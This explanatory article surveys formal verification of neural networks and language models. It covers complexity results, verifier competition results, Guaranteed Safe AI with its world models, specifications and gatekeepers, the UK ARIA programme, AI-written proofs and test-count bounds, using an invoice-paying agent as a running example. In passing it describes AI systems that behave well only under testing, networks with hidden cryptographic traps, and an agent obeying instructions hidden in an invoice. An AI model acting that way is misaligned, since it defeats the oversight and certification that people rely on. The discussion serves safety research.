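We can also do this without splitting. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Replacing both units with this linear upper bound gives y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. The inputs cancel, which leaves y ≤ 1. This method, called linear bound propagation, gives a tighter bound than intervals because it accounts for how the units depend on the same inputs. In larger networks, the slack from each linear bound builds up across layers, and the verifier still has to split cases.

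A unit is undecided if its input could be positive for some inputs in the set and negative for others. With k undecided units, there are 2^k combinations of "on" and "off", and within each combination the network is a linear function. Good verifiers rarely check every combination. They use branch and bound, which splits one unit at a time into its "on" and "off" cases, recomputes the bounds, and drops any case the bounds settle. If the bounds never settle a case early, the verifier has to check all 2^k combinations, and each additional undecided unit doubles the work.

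### How hard the worst cases are

No known method avoids this blow-up for every network. Großmann cites a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, which here is a counterexample. It is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP. So unless P = NP, no verifier can check such properties in polynomial time for every ReLU network.

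Turning a logic puzzle into a network shows why. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe test problems made this way in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each puzzle asks for yes/no values that satisfy a list of clauses. The clause "a or b or not c", for example, fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. A hidden unit that computes ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. The sum of such units, one per clause, is the number of failed clauses, and a few more units rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The network can then reach a certain output exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every puzzle.

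Certifying a network requires showing that no counterexample exists. This is the complement of an NP problem, so it belongs to the class coNP. A counterexample is always short, but unless NP = coNP, some true claims about networks have no short proof.

Language models are transformers, networks in which attention heads let each position in a text draw on other positions. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied a simplified kind, in which each head looks only at the single position with the highest score. They proved that deciding whether any string, of any length, makes such a transformer answer "yes" is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the transformer in the worst case. Under standard assumptions, the running time grows doubly exponentially. If "yes" stands for a forbidden output,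 a certifier must solve this problem to show that the transformer never produces it.

The proof uses a small transformer that checks whether a long string lists the successive steps of an enormous counter. It can do this because an attention head can compare each entry with the matching earlier one. If the transformer has size polynomial in n and answers "yes" only when the count is complete, the shortest string that makes it answer "yes" has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 10, that is more than 10^308 symbols.

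No deployed model reads strings that long. If the context is limited to, say, a million tokens, anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the model, which brings the problem back into NP. Real models also blend information from many positions, while the simplified models in these proofs choose one. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) defends the simplified models as a stepping stone, partly because real transformers often concentrate their attention on very few positions. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformer that cannot encode such counters and may take less computation to verify.

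### Does hardness make safety uncheckable?

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that it does, at least for highly capable systems. Yao's central theorem on verification is that deciding whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. The proof turns a logical formula into a system that is safe exactly when the formula is true for all values of its variables. The theorem is consistent with the result for ReLU networks, but Yao's conclusion about real AI systems also depends on premises that are much less well supported.

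Yao extends the theorem to systems that may fail at some small rate ε, provided that ε is below the smallest possible non-zero failure rate. If a system reads n yes/no values and every combination is equally likely, that smallest rate is 1/2^n, so a tolerance below it allows no failures at all. Yao then applies the result to a tolerance of one in a billion, which high-stakes uses might demand. But for n = 30 or more, one in a billion is larger than 1/2^n, so the proof does not cover it. For n = 29 or less, there are at most 537 million combinations, and a computer can test them all.

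Yao anticipates the objection that worst cases are rare in practice, and replies that a capable AI system will seek out edge cases, may behave well only during testing, and could cause irreversible harm with a single failure. These are good reasons to want a proof that covers the worst input. But the hardness theorem is about the worst network a verifier could be given, and a certifier can reject a network that is too hard to check, just as it can reject a program for that reason.

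Another of Yao's theorems, closer to the certifier's problem, describes a system with a hidden trap tied to a cryptographic key, so that finding the trap is as hard as breaking the cryptography. A dishonest developer could build such a system. A certifier could keep it out by refusing every network that the verifier cannot settle, but this would also exclude any useful networks that are just as hard to settle, so the drawback depends on how many of those there are.

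Yao also claims that safe ReLU networks have zero volume in the space of possible weights, so training would almost never find one. The small network above is a counterexample. It has nine parameters, counting the three biases that are set to zero. If we change all nine by up to 0.05 each, y stays below 1.42, so a region of networks around this one satisfies y ≤ 1.5. Yao's proof sketch assumes that a tiny change in the weights can always make a safe network unsafe, which is true only of networks at the edge of the safe region. In Yao's own simulation of 50,000 random linear systems, a small but nonzero share (0.372%) met the safety threshold.

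### Training a network so that it can be checked

Worst-case hardness means that some networks are intractable to verify, but not necessarily the useful ones. A well-known set of test problems uses 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each has 300 hidden units, so in principle there are about 2 × 10^90 combinations of active and inactive units to consider. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of under two minutes for each.

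How hard a network is to verify depends on both the function it computes and how it computes it. A tool called ReluSplitter makes a network harder to verify without changing its behaviour, by making more of its units undecided. Developers can make verification easier through certified training, which penalises a network during training when its provable bounds are loose and so steers it towards weights that a verifier can handle.

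This works, but it makes the networks less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six image classifiers trained in this way. One of them correctly labelled 83.5% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, whereas ordinary networks label well over 90% correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a verifier proved that the label was right and would stay right if every colour value changed by up to 2/255. When the permitted change was 8/255, a network of the same design labelled 57.2% of the images correctly, and the verified share was 35.5%.

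Even on these six networks, the verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 checks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check. Widening the first network raised its accuracy to 85.4%, but lowered the share of images with a proof to 60.3% and raised the share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3%. Nobody has shown that a model with the abilities of a leading language model could be trained to be verifiable, and the loss of accuracy on small photographs is not encouraging.

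### What verifiers can prove in practice

The best overview of the field is VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which verifiers tackle the same problems on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) ranks seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with case splitting, won both years. In the main part of the 2026 competition, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

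The table gives the winner's results on some of the problems.

| Network and question | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo classifier (VGGNet16): does the label survive small pixel changes? | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Photo classifiers (CIFAR-100): same question | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic sign recognition: same question | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
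| Small vision transformers: same question | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance: is the advice acceptable? | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier: does the label survive rewording? | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved all 18 claims about a network with 138 million parameters, though some of those claims allow changes to only a few pixels. It left 77 of 200 claims undecided for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The team that proposed those transformers had already cut them down to two or three layers to make them manageable.

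The sentence classifier is the only entry in the table that deals with language, but the result is weaker than it looks. A separate, much larger model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier examines only the small network that classifies those numbers. The proof covers every point in a box drawn around some rewordings of a sentence, but a new rewording could fall outside the box.

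Some tools can handle larger networks by giving up on proof. Two of the competitors, NNV and n2v, include a method based on conformal prediction, which uses sampled data to compute a bound that holds with a stated probability. The result is closer to a bound on the failure rate than to a guarantee for every input.

A "proved" verdict is also only as reliable as the tool that gives it. The organisers usually do not know the right answers in advance, so they catch a false proof when another tool finds a valid counterexample. The designers of the vision transformer problems had removed most cases with counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would have scored almost perfectly. One tool, ACT, reported 200 proofs out of 200, against 123 for the overall winner. ACT also received ten penalties for incorrect answers on other problems, so its perfect score is weak evidence that all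 200 proofs are correct. The organisers penalised even the winner once, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

The organisers hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that others can check. Until then, most of these verdicts fall short of a certificate, since an outsider has to trust the verifier's code. Rounding also weakens these verdicts. Many verifiers are designed for exact arithmetic, but real hardware rounds at every step, so an input very close to the limit can pass on one machine and fail on another.

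### Proofs about language models

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound black-box verifier for a language model might have to try every possible text. A proof therefore needs a set of inputs that can be described compactly, such as the invoice agent's fixed electronic format.

Limiting how strongly a network can react to any change in its input does not avoid the problem, because the limits multiply from layer to layer. If each of 50 layers can at most double a difference, the bound for the whole network is a factor of about 10^15. The same paper adds that strict limits would stop attention from switching sharply between positions, which a model needs to do to carry out algorithms.

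Existing proofs about language models concern parts of the models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from a common interpretability method in which researchers train a simpler network to imitate one layer and then read its "features", units with labels that people can understand. An auditor who relies on the labels needs to know that the imitation is accurate. In one example, replacing words with synonyms in a request about cultivating a pathogen changed its features to ones about workplace culture, so the auditor would have let the request through.

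Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to bound the largest difference between a layer and its imitation over a whole set of internal states. Most of their detailed results are for GPT-2, a model from 2019, though they also ran the method on models with one to two billion parameters. In an early layer of GPT-2, they typically proved that no coordinate differed by more than 1, which is about as much as the model's own internal state can change when the input is reworded. The bounds were looser in later layers. Training the imitation to be easier to verify cut the bound by about 90% in the layer they tested.

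Even then, they could prove robustness to rewording for only two or three of the 20 most active features. They attributed this to GPT-2 itself, which better verification cannot make more stable. The model changed its next-word prediction in 21% of the cases where they replaced a single word with a synonym.

These results also do not yet prove anything about a whole model. Joining the layers' proofs requires showing that every possible output of one block falls inside the set of inputs that the next block's proof covers. Ladner and Althoff instead built each layer's set from sampled internal states, and the set at layer 6 of GPT-2 was about five times too small to connect the proofs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on where attention goes in the first two layers of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and in one early layer of the larger GPT-2 medium. The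 tests covered three to five text samples.

The largest open-weight language models have around a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as GPT-2. They run once for every token they write, and each token becomes part of the next input. A proof about a 1,000-token answer would have to follow the possible outputs through 1,000 runs. A proof about an agent would also have to cover whatever its tools might return between runs.

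### The condition that is missing

Faster computers and better verifiers, including ones that AI models write, should narrow this gap, but someone would still have to specify the condition to prove. Most of the properties in the competition concern stability, meaning that a small change to the input leaves the answer the same. Stability is useful in an image classifier, but a network that gives every image the same label is also stable. For the invoice agent, stability can be the wrong property, because changing one digit of an account number should often change the agent's decision from paying to refusing.

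Verifiers can prove other properties when the network's output has a plain meaning. The aircraft networks choose from five pieces of advice, and engineers can write down which advice is unacceptable in which situation. In other competition problems, verifiers check whether a controller keeps a drone stable, or whether predicted settings for a power grid stay within the grid's physical limits. In each case, someone could write the requirement as a formula over the network's inputs and outputs.

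Nobody has such a formula for "causes harm" in terms of the tokens a language model reads and writes. Suppose the invoice agent sends a colleague the message "Please add the supplier's new account to the list." This is routine work if the account belongs to the supplier, but it helps steal the money if the account belongs to a thief. The text may not reveal who owns the account, so no condition on the text alone can separate the two cases.

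Some conditions on text are easy to write, such as "no request to pay an account not on the list". A verifier could in principle prove that the model never produces such a request, but the payment check already enforces that rule with far less effort. Proofs about the weights would be most valuable for harms that no simple check can recognise, but for those harms the verifier has no condition to prove. To write one, the certifier would have to describe how the model's words affect the world.

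## Proofs that depend on a written specification and a model of the world

Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of proposals for writing that description down and proving that an AI system is safe relative to it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues defined the family and made the main case for it in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want the developers of powerful AI to show, with numbers, that the risk is acceptably low, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must. They doubt that testing alone can show this, because testers can miss serious failures and conditions change after deployment. They draw a comparison with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s, a rate that fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory.

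Every guarantee of this kind depends on a correct description of the world. Most of the argument about the approach is over whether anyone can write one good enough for the risks that matter.

### World model, specification and verifier

The design has three components. A world model takes a situation and a proposed action and returns the possible consequences, usually with probabilities. A safety specification defines which courses of events are acceptable, and can also limit the probability of an unacceptable one. The verifier takes the world model, the specification, and either the AI system or one of its outputs. It returns a certificate, which may be a proof that the specification always holds or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

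A network verifier can prove only statements about a network's inputs and outputs. With a world model, the statements can also be about outcomes, such as who ends up with the money.

An AI system can submit each plan with a proof that the plan meets the specification, and a gatekeeper can check the proof before letting the plan through. The verifier then doesn't have to examine the system's weights, so the system can be a trillion-parameter network that nobody understands. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one. This approach avoids the main obstacle to proofs about large networks, but it works only for plans whose safety someone can state and prove.

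Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Their scales run from 0 to 5 for world models, 0 to 7 for specifications and 0 to 10 for verifiers. The table shows some of the levels.

| Component | Low | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1: a trained simulator that works as a black box | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the requirement holds in every possible world |
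| Specification | 2: rules in plain language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written formal rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 1: improvised tests | 5: an automated search for failures that also uses the system's internal states | 10: a sound bound on the failure probability, with a proof short enough for people to read |

On this scale, a strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier can still work by searching through cases, but it must be able to calculate how much it has left uncovered.

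A world model at level 5 amounts to strong alignment, since the requirement then holds whatever the world is like. The paper suggests this level for parts such as sensors, but says nobody will achieve the same rigour for social phenomena. One system can combine a strict model of its machinery with a looser model of the people around it.

### A bound on payments to thieves

Suppose the invoice agent's harness already blocks payments to accounts that are not on the list. A thief can still get paid by getting an account onto the list. The company therefore wants a specification about who receives the money. In any year, the probability of paying an account that belongs to none of its suppliers must be at most 1%.

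No proof of this can start without a model of accounts, staff and attackers. Here is a simple one, with invented numbers.

- The list contains only genuine accounts at the start of the year. A new account joins it only when a member of staff approves the change after phoning the supplier.
- Staff approve a fraudulent request with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, whatever the request looks like and whatever has happened before.
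- Thieves make at most 50 fraudulent requests a year, and have no other way to change the list or move money.

A thief gets paid only if staff approve at least one fraudulent request. With at most 50 requests, and a probability of at most 0.0001 for each, the chance that a thief gets paid is at most 50 × 0.0001 = 0.5%. This is below the 1% limit, so the verifier can issue a certificate.

The proof does not depend on how the agent behaves. The agent could obey instructions hidden in an invoice, or write to staff on a thief's behalf, and the bound would still hold, because the assumption about staff covers every possible request. The remaining risk is that this assumption is wrong. If thieves learn to imitate suppliers' voices, staff might approve 1 fraudulent request in 100. Every step of the proof would still be valid, but the chance that at least one of 50 fraudulent requests succeeds would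 be 1 − 0.99^50, or almost 40%.

An inequality separates the two kinds of error. Let p be the bound that the verifier proved, m the probability that the world breaks one of the model's assumptions, and v the probability that the proof itself is wrong, for example because the checker has a bug. Then:

P(payment to a thief) ≤ p + m + v

If neither error occurs, the probability of a payment to a thief is at most p. At worst, every error leads to such a payment, which adds at most m + v. Suppose p is 0.5%, m is 5% and v is one in a million. The total is just over 5.5%, of which 5 percentage points come from possible errors in the model. A flawless checker would barely lower this bound, and a proof that p is zero would still leave it at about 5%.

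Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound for risks that build up over time. If a proof shows that the system meets its specification relative to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then the system meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With one step a day and ε at 1 in 10,000, the bound is 96.4% over a year. With ε at 1 in 1,000, it falls to 69.4%.

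Somebody has to estimate ε and m from evidence about the world, because no theorem gives their values. The estimates may not stay accurate, since thieves look for places where the model is wrong. For example, a thief who hears about the phone call will try to change the supplier's phone number first.

### Which requirement to write down

The top level of specification covers everything people might want, in every context. Großmann argues that no such target exists, and that even if one did, alignment would be neither achievable nor sufficient.

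Großmann argues first that the target of alignment is contested and keeps changing. People disagree about values, and what they do is only partial evidence of what they want. Social norms change too, and AI systems may help to change the values by which people judge them, which he calls "performative target shift". Judging a system by its results doesn't solve the problem. An AI system that invented the transformer in 2000 would have seemed aligned at the time, but if transformers caused severe harm decades later, a test based on outcomes would then relabel the system as misaligned. He concludes that a certifier has to define the target in advance. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for the one correct set of values, but says that somebody must then define a fair process.

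He argues that no one can guarantee an AI system will meet even a fixed target in open-ended conditions. He draws on the worst-case theorems about programs and networks, and on the weaknesses of monitoring and training. He discusses Guaranteed Safe AI as a counterpoint, but says its guarantees depend on the chosen specification and world model, and that a sufficiently accurate model is a strong assumption in a changing environment. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that the guarantees depend on both, so the dispute is over how often the model can be accurate enough.

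The remaining claim is that aligned parts can form a harmful whole. In one experiment Großmann cites, Shen and colleagues built organisations of several agents from models trained to follow the written principles of Anthropic's Claude. The organisations met business goals better than single agents did, but scored worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The experiments therefore support a weaker claim, that safety training doesn't reliably carry over to groups. His example of predictive policing supports the original claim better. If a city sends more police to a district, they record more crime there, which brings still more police, even when every record is accurate.

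But a certificate may need only a much narrower requirement. Großmann accepts that people can state some targets explicitly, such as keeping an agent to approved actions. Dalrymple and colleagues list others that they think are within reach: a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area. People can write these down without settling what humanity values. For example, the company and its bank could agree on which accounts the agent may pay even if they disagreed about almost everything else.

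Such requirements also suit a system that is good at finding loopholes. When a system optimises a proxy for "harm", the proxy tends to become a worse measure of harm. A rule that lists permitted actions is less vulnerable to this, provided the list means what it appears to mean. Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely. "Earn as much as possible" would not qualify, because a system could always earn more.

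But a rule about actions does not cover the combined effect of the actions it permits. Großmann imagines a small group of hackers who would give up on an unfamiliar target without help. An AI system explains the software's architecture, interprets logs and adapts code for them. Each piece of help is acceptable by itself, but together they make the attack possible. Invoice agents could cause similar harm by accident. If each of a thousand companies authorises its agent to dispute doubtful bills, and disputing a bill costs almost nothing, a small supplier could receive more disputes in a week than it can answer in a year, even though every agent is within its rules. A narrow certificate avoids the disagreement about values, but it does not protect against this sort of harm unless somebody foresees it and writes another rule.

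### Can the model match the world?

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can turn the relevant parts of the world into such a system. His best example is the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that certain bugs would not make the lander's software fail, but they proved nothing about whether the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so eliminating every software fault would still leave about 80%. He expects proofs about AI to cover, at best, rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods.

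Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes a similar point from a software tester's perspective. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that generates test cases to check programs against stated properties. He likes formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much. He says model weights are "completely intractable to reason about", and that a world model doesn't remove the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why.

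The gatekeeper design avoids the objection about weights because it checks plans rather than the network. The objection about moving the problem is harder to answer. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The invoice example partly supports them, since writing its threat model of staff and attackers as numbers shows that doubling the approval rate doubles the bound. But stating the assumptions as numbers doesn't make them any more accurate, and a certificate with a proof attached may persuade people to trust assumptions they would have questioned in a memo.

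They also argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans. If the world is predictable enough for that, they say, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker needs to predict the course of only one plan, whereas the certifier's model has to cover every plan the system might try. The AI's knowledge may also be spread across weights that nobody can audit.

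Their most useful reply is that where people are too complicated to predict, a model can allow a whole set of behaviours, and the specification must then hold for every one of them. Such a model can be sound without being precise, just as "below 50 degrees" can be true of a temperature that nobody has measured exactly. But a model loose enough to be true may be too loose to prove anything with. If the company allows for staff who might approve anything, the only bound it can prove is 100%. To prove a tighter bound, it would have to change the process, perhaps by requiring a second approval from the bank, and then make assumptions about the bank.

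A dispute over DNA synthesis illustrates this trade-off. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed machines that provably cannot synthesise dangerous DNA. Dickson replied that precisely predicting a new virus's effects on people would require simulating a human body, with its about 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes. Hatfield-Dodds said the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

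Omohundro answered that they had never meant the machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would keep a list of approved sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. That is far more practical, but the proof no longer covers the biology. Safety now depends on the board's list being right, just as the invoice agent's safety depends on whoever maintains the list of accounts. Another defence of the idea is to reject any sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter a human cell. This would require models of pairs of proteins rather than whole bodies, but it would block some useful gene therapies and miss DNA that causes harm by another route, such as gene editing.

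#### Watching for errors after deployment

Advocates of the approach also want monitors that compare the world model with what actually happens and switch to a simple backup system when the two diverge. For the invoice agent, the assumption about the number of fraudulent requests is easy to protect. If the harness freezes the list after 50 change requests of any kind, at most 50 can be fraudulent, and the company no longer has to guess how many thieves will try. The approval rate is much harder to monitor, because a successful fraud looks like an ordinary approval until the real supplier asks for its money.

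Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes to make this comparison continuous. Current methods that combine learning with verification usually need an accurate model of the relevant dangers, complete knowledge of how the environment works, or a small problem. Delgrange says these assumptions fail in open-ended settings. He describes a warehouse robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it. The verifier should mark that route as uncertified until the robot has more data. This is a research proposal, and part of the difficulty is that the robot must recognise that it knows too little about the shortcut before it encounters a forklift there.

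#### Safer tools and trusted machines

Some advocates hope that verified tools could replace powerful agents. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best. He also thinks the arrangement is unstable, because anyone can ask a tool which action to take next, run that question in a loop and connect the answers to a robot. Tegmark and Omohundro would respond by building gatekeepers into the infrastructure, so that the robot or DNA synthesiser will not act without a valid proof. For self-driving vehicles, Omohundro wants manufacturers to supply machine-checkable certificates at several levels, from the chips to the vehicle's effects on society. Gatekeepers could guard against a tool run in a loop, but only where infrastructure owners install them.

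Dickson also points out that a buyer who can check that a proof is valid may still not know whether it applies to the machine they were sold. Chatbot users cannot see what is running on the server. Cryptographic signatures can tie a proof to a particular piece of software, but the buyer still has to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

In a comment on Dickson's essay, Omohundro agreed with most of the specific points but not with the conclusions. He expected much more powerful adversaries within a decade, and AI systems that are much better at mathematics. AI systems have since become much better at mathematics. The prospect of more powerful adversaries is a reason to want guarantees, but it doesn't make a world model more accurate.

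Critics also complain that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful general-purpose AI to argue that it is important. There is some truth in this. One of the paper's co-authors has conceded that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal specification of safety, and suggests applying it to electrical grids and supply chains instead. Many narrow guarantees could still be very valuable, but together they would not guarantee the safety of an agent with open-ended tasks.

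### What the UK programme has demonstrated

The largest practical attempt is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. The plan was to have frontier AI do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. A successful demonstration might persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. In April 2025, nine teams across the UK were to work on methods for applying such guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

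The programme then changed course twice. In November 2025 it dropped an £18 million project to train specialised AI for writing models and proofs. Dalrymple said in an interview with ARIA (2025) that he now expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon. Later the programme cancelled the next round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity.

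Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, says the direction changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's overview page, adds that the original plan allowed for the possibility that developers would keep high-risk AI off the open market, which events had since ruled out. A gatekeeper for one power grid does little to reduce the risk from a model that anyone can use directly.

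These reasons concern timing and politics, so the change is not evidence that the method fails. But the cancelled round would have tested whether a guarantee can hold for a physical process, which Dickson doubts. ARIA's overview describes no AI system that runs such a process under a quantitative guarantee. The most concrete result it reports from the earlier applications is a library of mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains. The team that built it interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and is now working with companies on possible uses. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists many theoretical projects, some finished, on languages for describing uncertain systems and on certificates for their behaviour.

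The cybersecurity part now has £22 million and eight projects, with targets ranging from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for proposals, sets out eight-week cycles. A team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, an independent red team attacks it for a week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. Projects were due to start in September 2026 and run until November 2027, so most of the evidence is not yet available.

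Between 2012 and 2017, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA set a good precedent by building formally verified flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter, that expert attackers could not break. Software also suits guarantees because its designers choose the rules by which it runs. ARIA aims only to cover "pure cyber" attacks, which work entirely by sending data to a machine. This excludes attacks that rely on persuading staff, such as a thief talking an employee into approving a new account, as well as those that rely on badly configured systems, compromised suppliers or physical leaks of information. ARIA estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30–40% of cybercrime costs.

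ARIA acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete, that a threat model may omit real attacks, and that the trusted parts of a system may rest on assumptions that fail in deployment, so using red teams is sensible. The red team is looking for m in the inequality. It cannot prove that m is small, but each successful attack identifies an assumption that needs fixing.

### What changes when AI writes the proofs

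Formal proofs used to take too much work to be practical for most software. Engineers spent about 27 person-years verifying seL4, an operating system kernel with 9,300 lines of code. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and around 100,000 lines of proof.

AI has already reduced the effort these proofs take. In a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, Bursuc and colleagues gave general-purpose models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write a program for each, with a proof that the program met the specification. The models, which are now out of date, succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

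Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) describes a result on real software. The organisation that develops Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found on almost every computer, as a Lean program. The AI had no special training in proving theorems. The project then proved that compressing any data and decompressing the result always returns exactly the original:

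decompress(compress(x)) = x for every x

Nobody has to trust the AI that found such a proof, because a small checker can confirm each step. Even if the AI is careless or hostile, the worst it can do is fail to produce a valid proof, as long as the checker has no bugs the AI can exploit.

But someone has to choose the theorem, and this one is weaker than it may seem. A program that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The theorem also covers only files that the compressor produced, whereas an attacker would send the decompressor a malicious file. It is still valuable, because silently corrupted data is a serious failure, but a company that wanted protection from malicious files would need to state and prove a different theorem.

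The benchmark has the same limitation, since the models received ready-made specifications. Ammann writes that as proofs scale up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must therefore audit carefully. AI can also help here by suggesting specifications, looking for contradictions, and finding cases where two versions of a rule disagree. For instance, two versions of the payment rule might differ over a newly sold supplier whose old owner still controls the account. Someone at the company then has to decide which version to use.

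When proofs take less work, it becomes practical to verify more of the software around a model. A company could have the invoice agent's payment check proved correct, along with the code that maintains the list and perhaps the operating system beneath them. Few companies would have considered this when each component took 27 person-years of work. The extra verification reduces v and the part of m that comes from assuming that the software works as intended. It does not change the assumptions about staff, suppliers and thieves.

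The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 research agenda, treated strong assurance for frontier AI as an open research problem. Later work has not changed that judgement for the models themselves, because verifiers are still far from handling a leading language model and no one has published a formal specification of harm that would suit one. But the judgement already looks dated for the software around a model, and it may soon be hard to justify leaving a payment check without a proof.

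The model of the world has to be tested by observation, because deduction can't show how often the company's staff approve a fraudulent request. The company could estimate this by sending them fake requests and counting how many they approve.

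## What a finite number of tests can show

Suppose the company sends its staff 300 fake requests to add a supplier's account, and they approve none. The company can say with 95% confidence that staff approve fewer than 1 in 100 such requests, but its model of the world assumes a rate of 1 in 10,000. To support that assumption, the company would have to send about 30,000 fake requests and see staff refuse them all. The same arithmetic applies to tests of the invoice agent.

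### The 3/n bound

Let p be the agent's failure probability, and suppose that each test is an independent draw from the deployment distribution. The agent passes one test with probability 1 − p, so it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which is never more than e^(−pn). If p were ln(1/α)/n or higher, a clean run would therefore have a probability of at most α. A tester who sees a clean run can state that

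p < ln(1/α)/n, with confidence 1 − α.

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln 20 is about 3, so the bound is about 3/n. For 99% it is about 4.6/n. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* gives the same requirements for software that acts on demand. The software must handle 30,000 demands without failure to support a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 demands at 95% confidence, or 46,000 at 99%.

| Tests, all passed | 95% bound on the failure probability | Average failures the bound still allows in 10 million uses |
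|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |

A thousand companies that each process 2,000 invoices a day would reach 10 million uses in five days. The last column gives an upper bound, and the agent may never fail. But no number of tests without a failure brings that bound down to zero, so tests of this kind can support a bound on the failure rate but can't establish strong alignment.

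One failure in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a tester whose plan allows for one failure needs about 4.7 million tests to support a limit of 1 in a million. If the developer repairs the agent after a failure, the count starts again because the earlier tests were of a different system.

Starting again also lets a company cheat, perhaps without meaning to. Suppose the agent pays a stranger once in 1,000 invoices, and the company requires 3,000 tests in a row without an error. The agent has about a 5% chance of passing. If the company makes repairs that achieve nothing and repeats the whole series each time, the agent is more likely than not to pass by the 14th attempt, so a certificate that mentions only the last attempt would be badly misleading.

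### Targets out of reach

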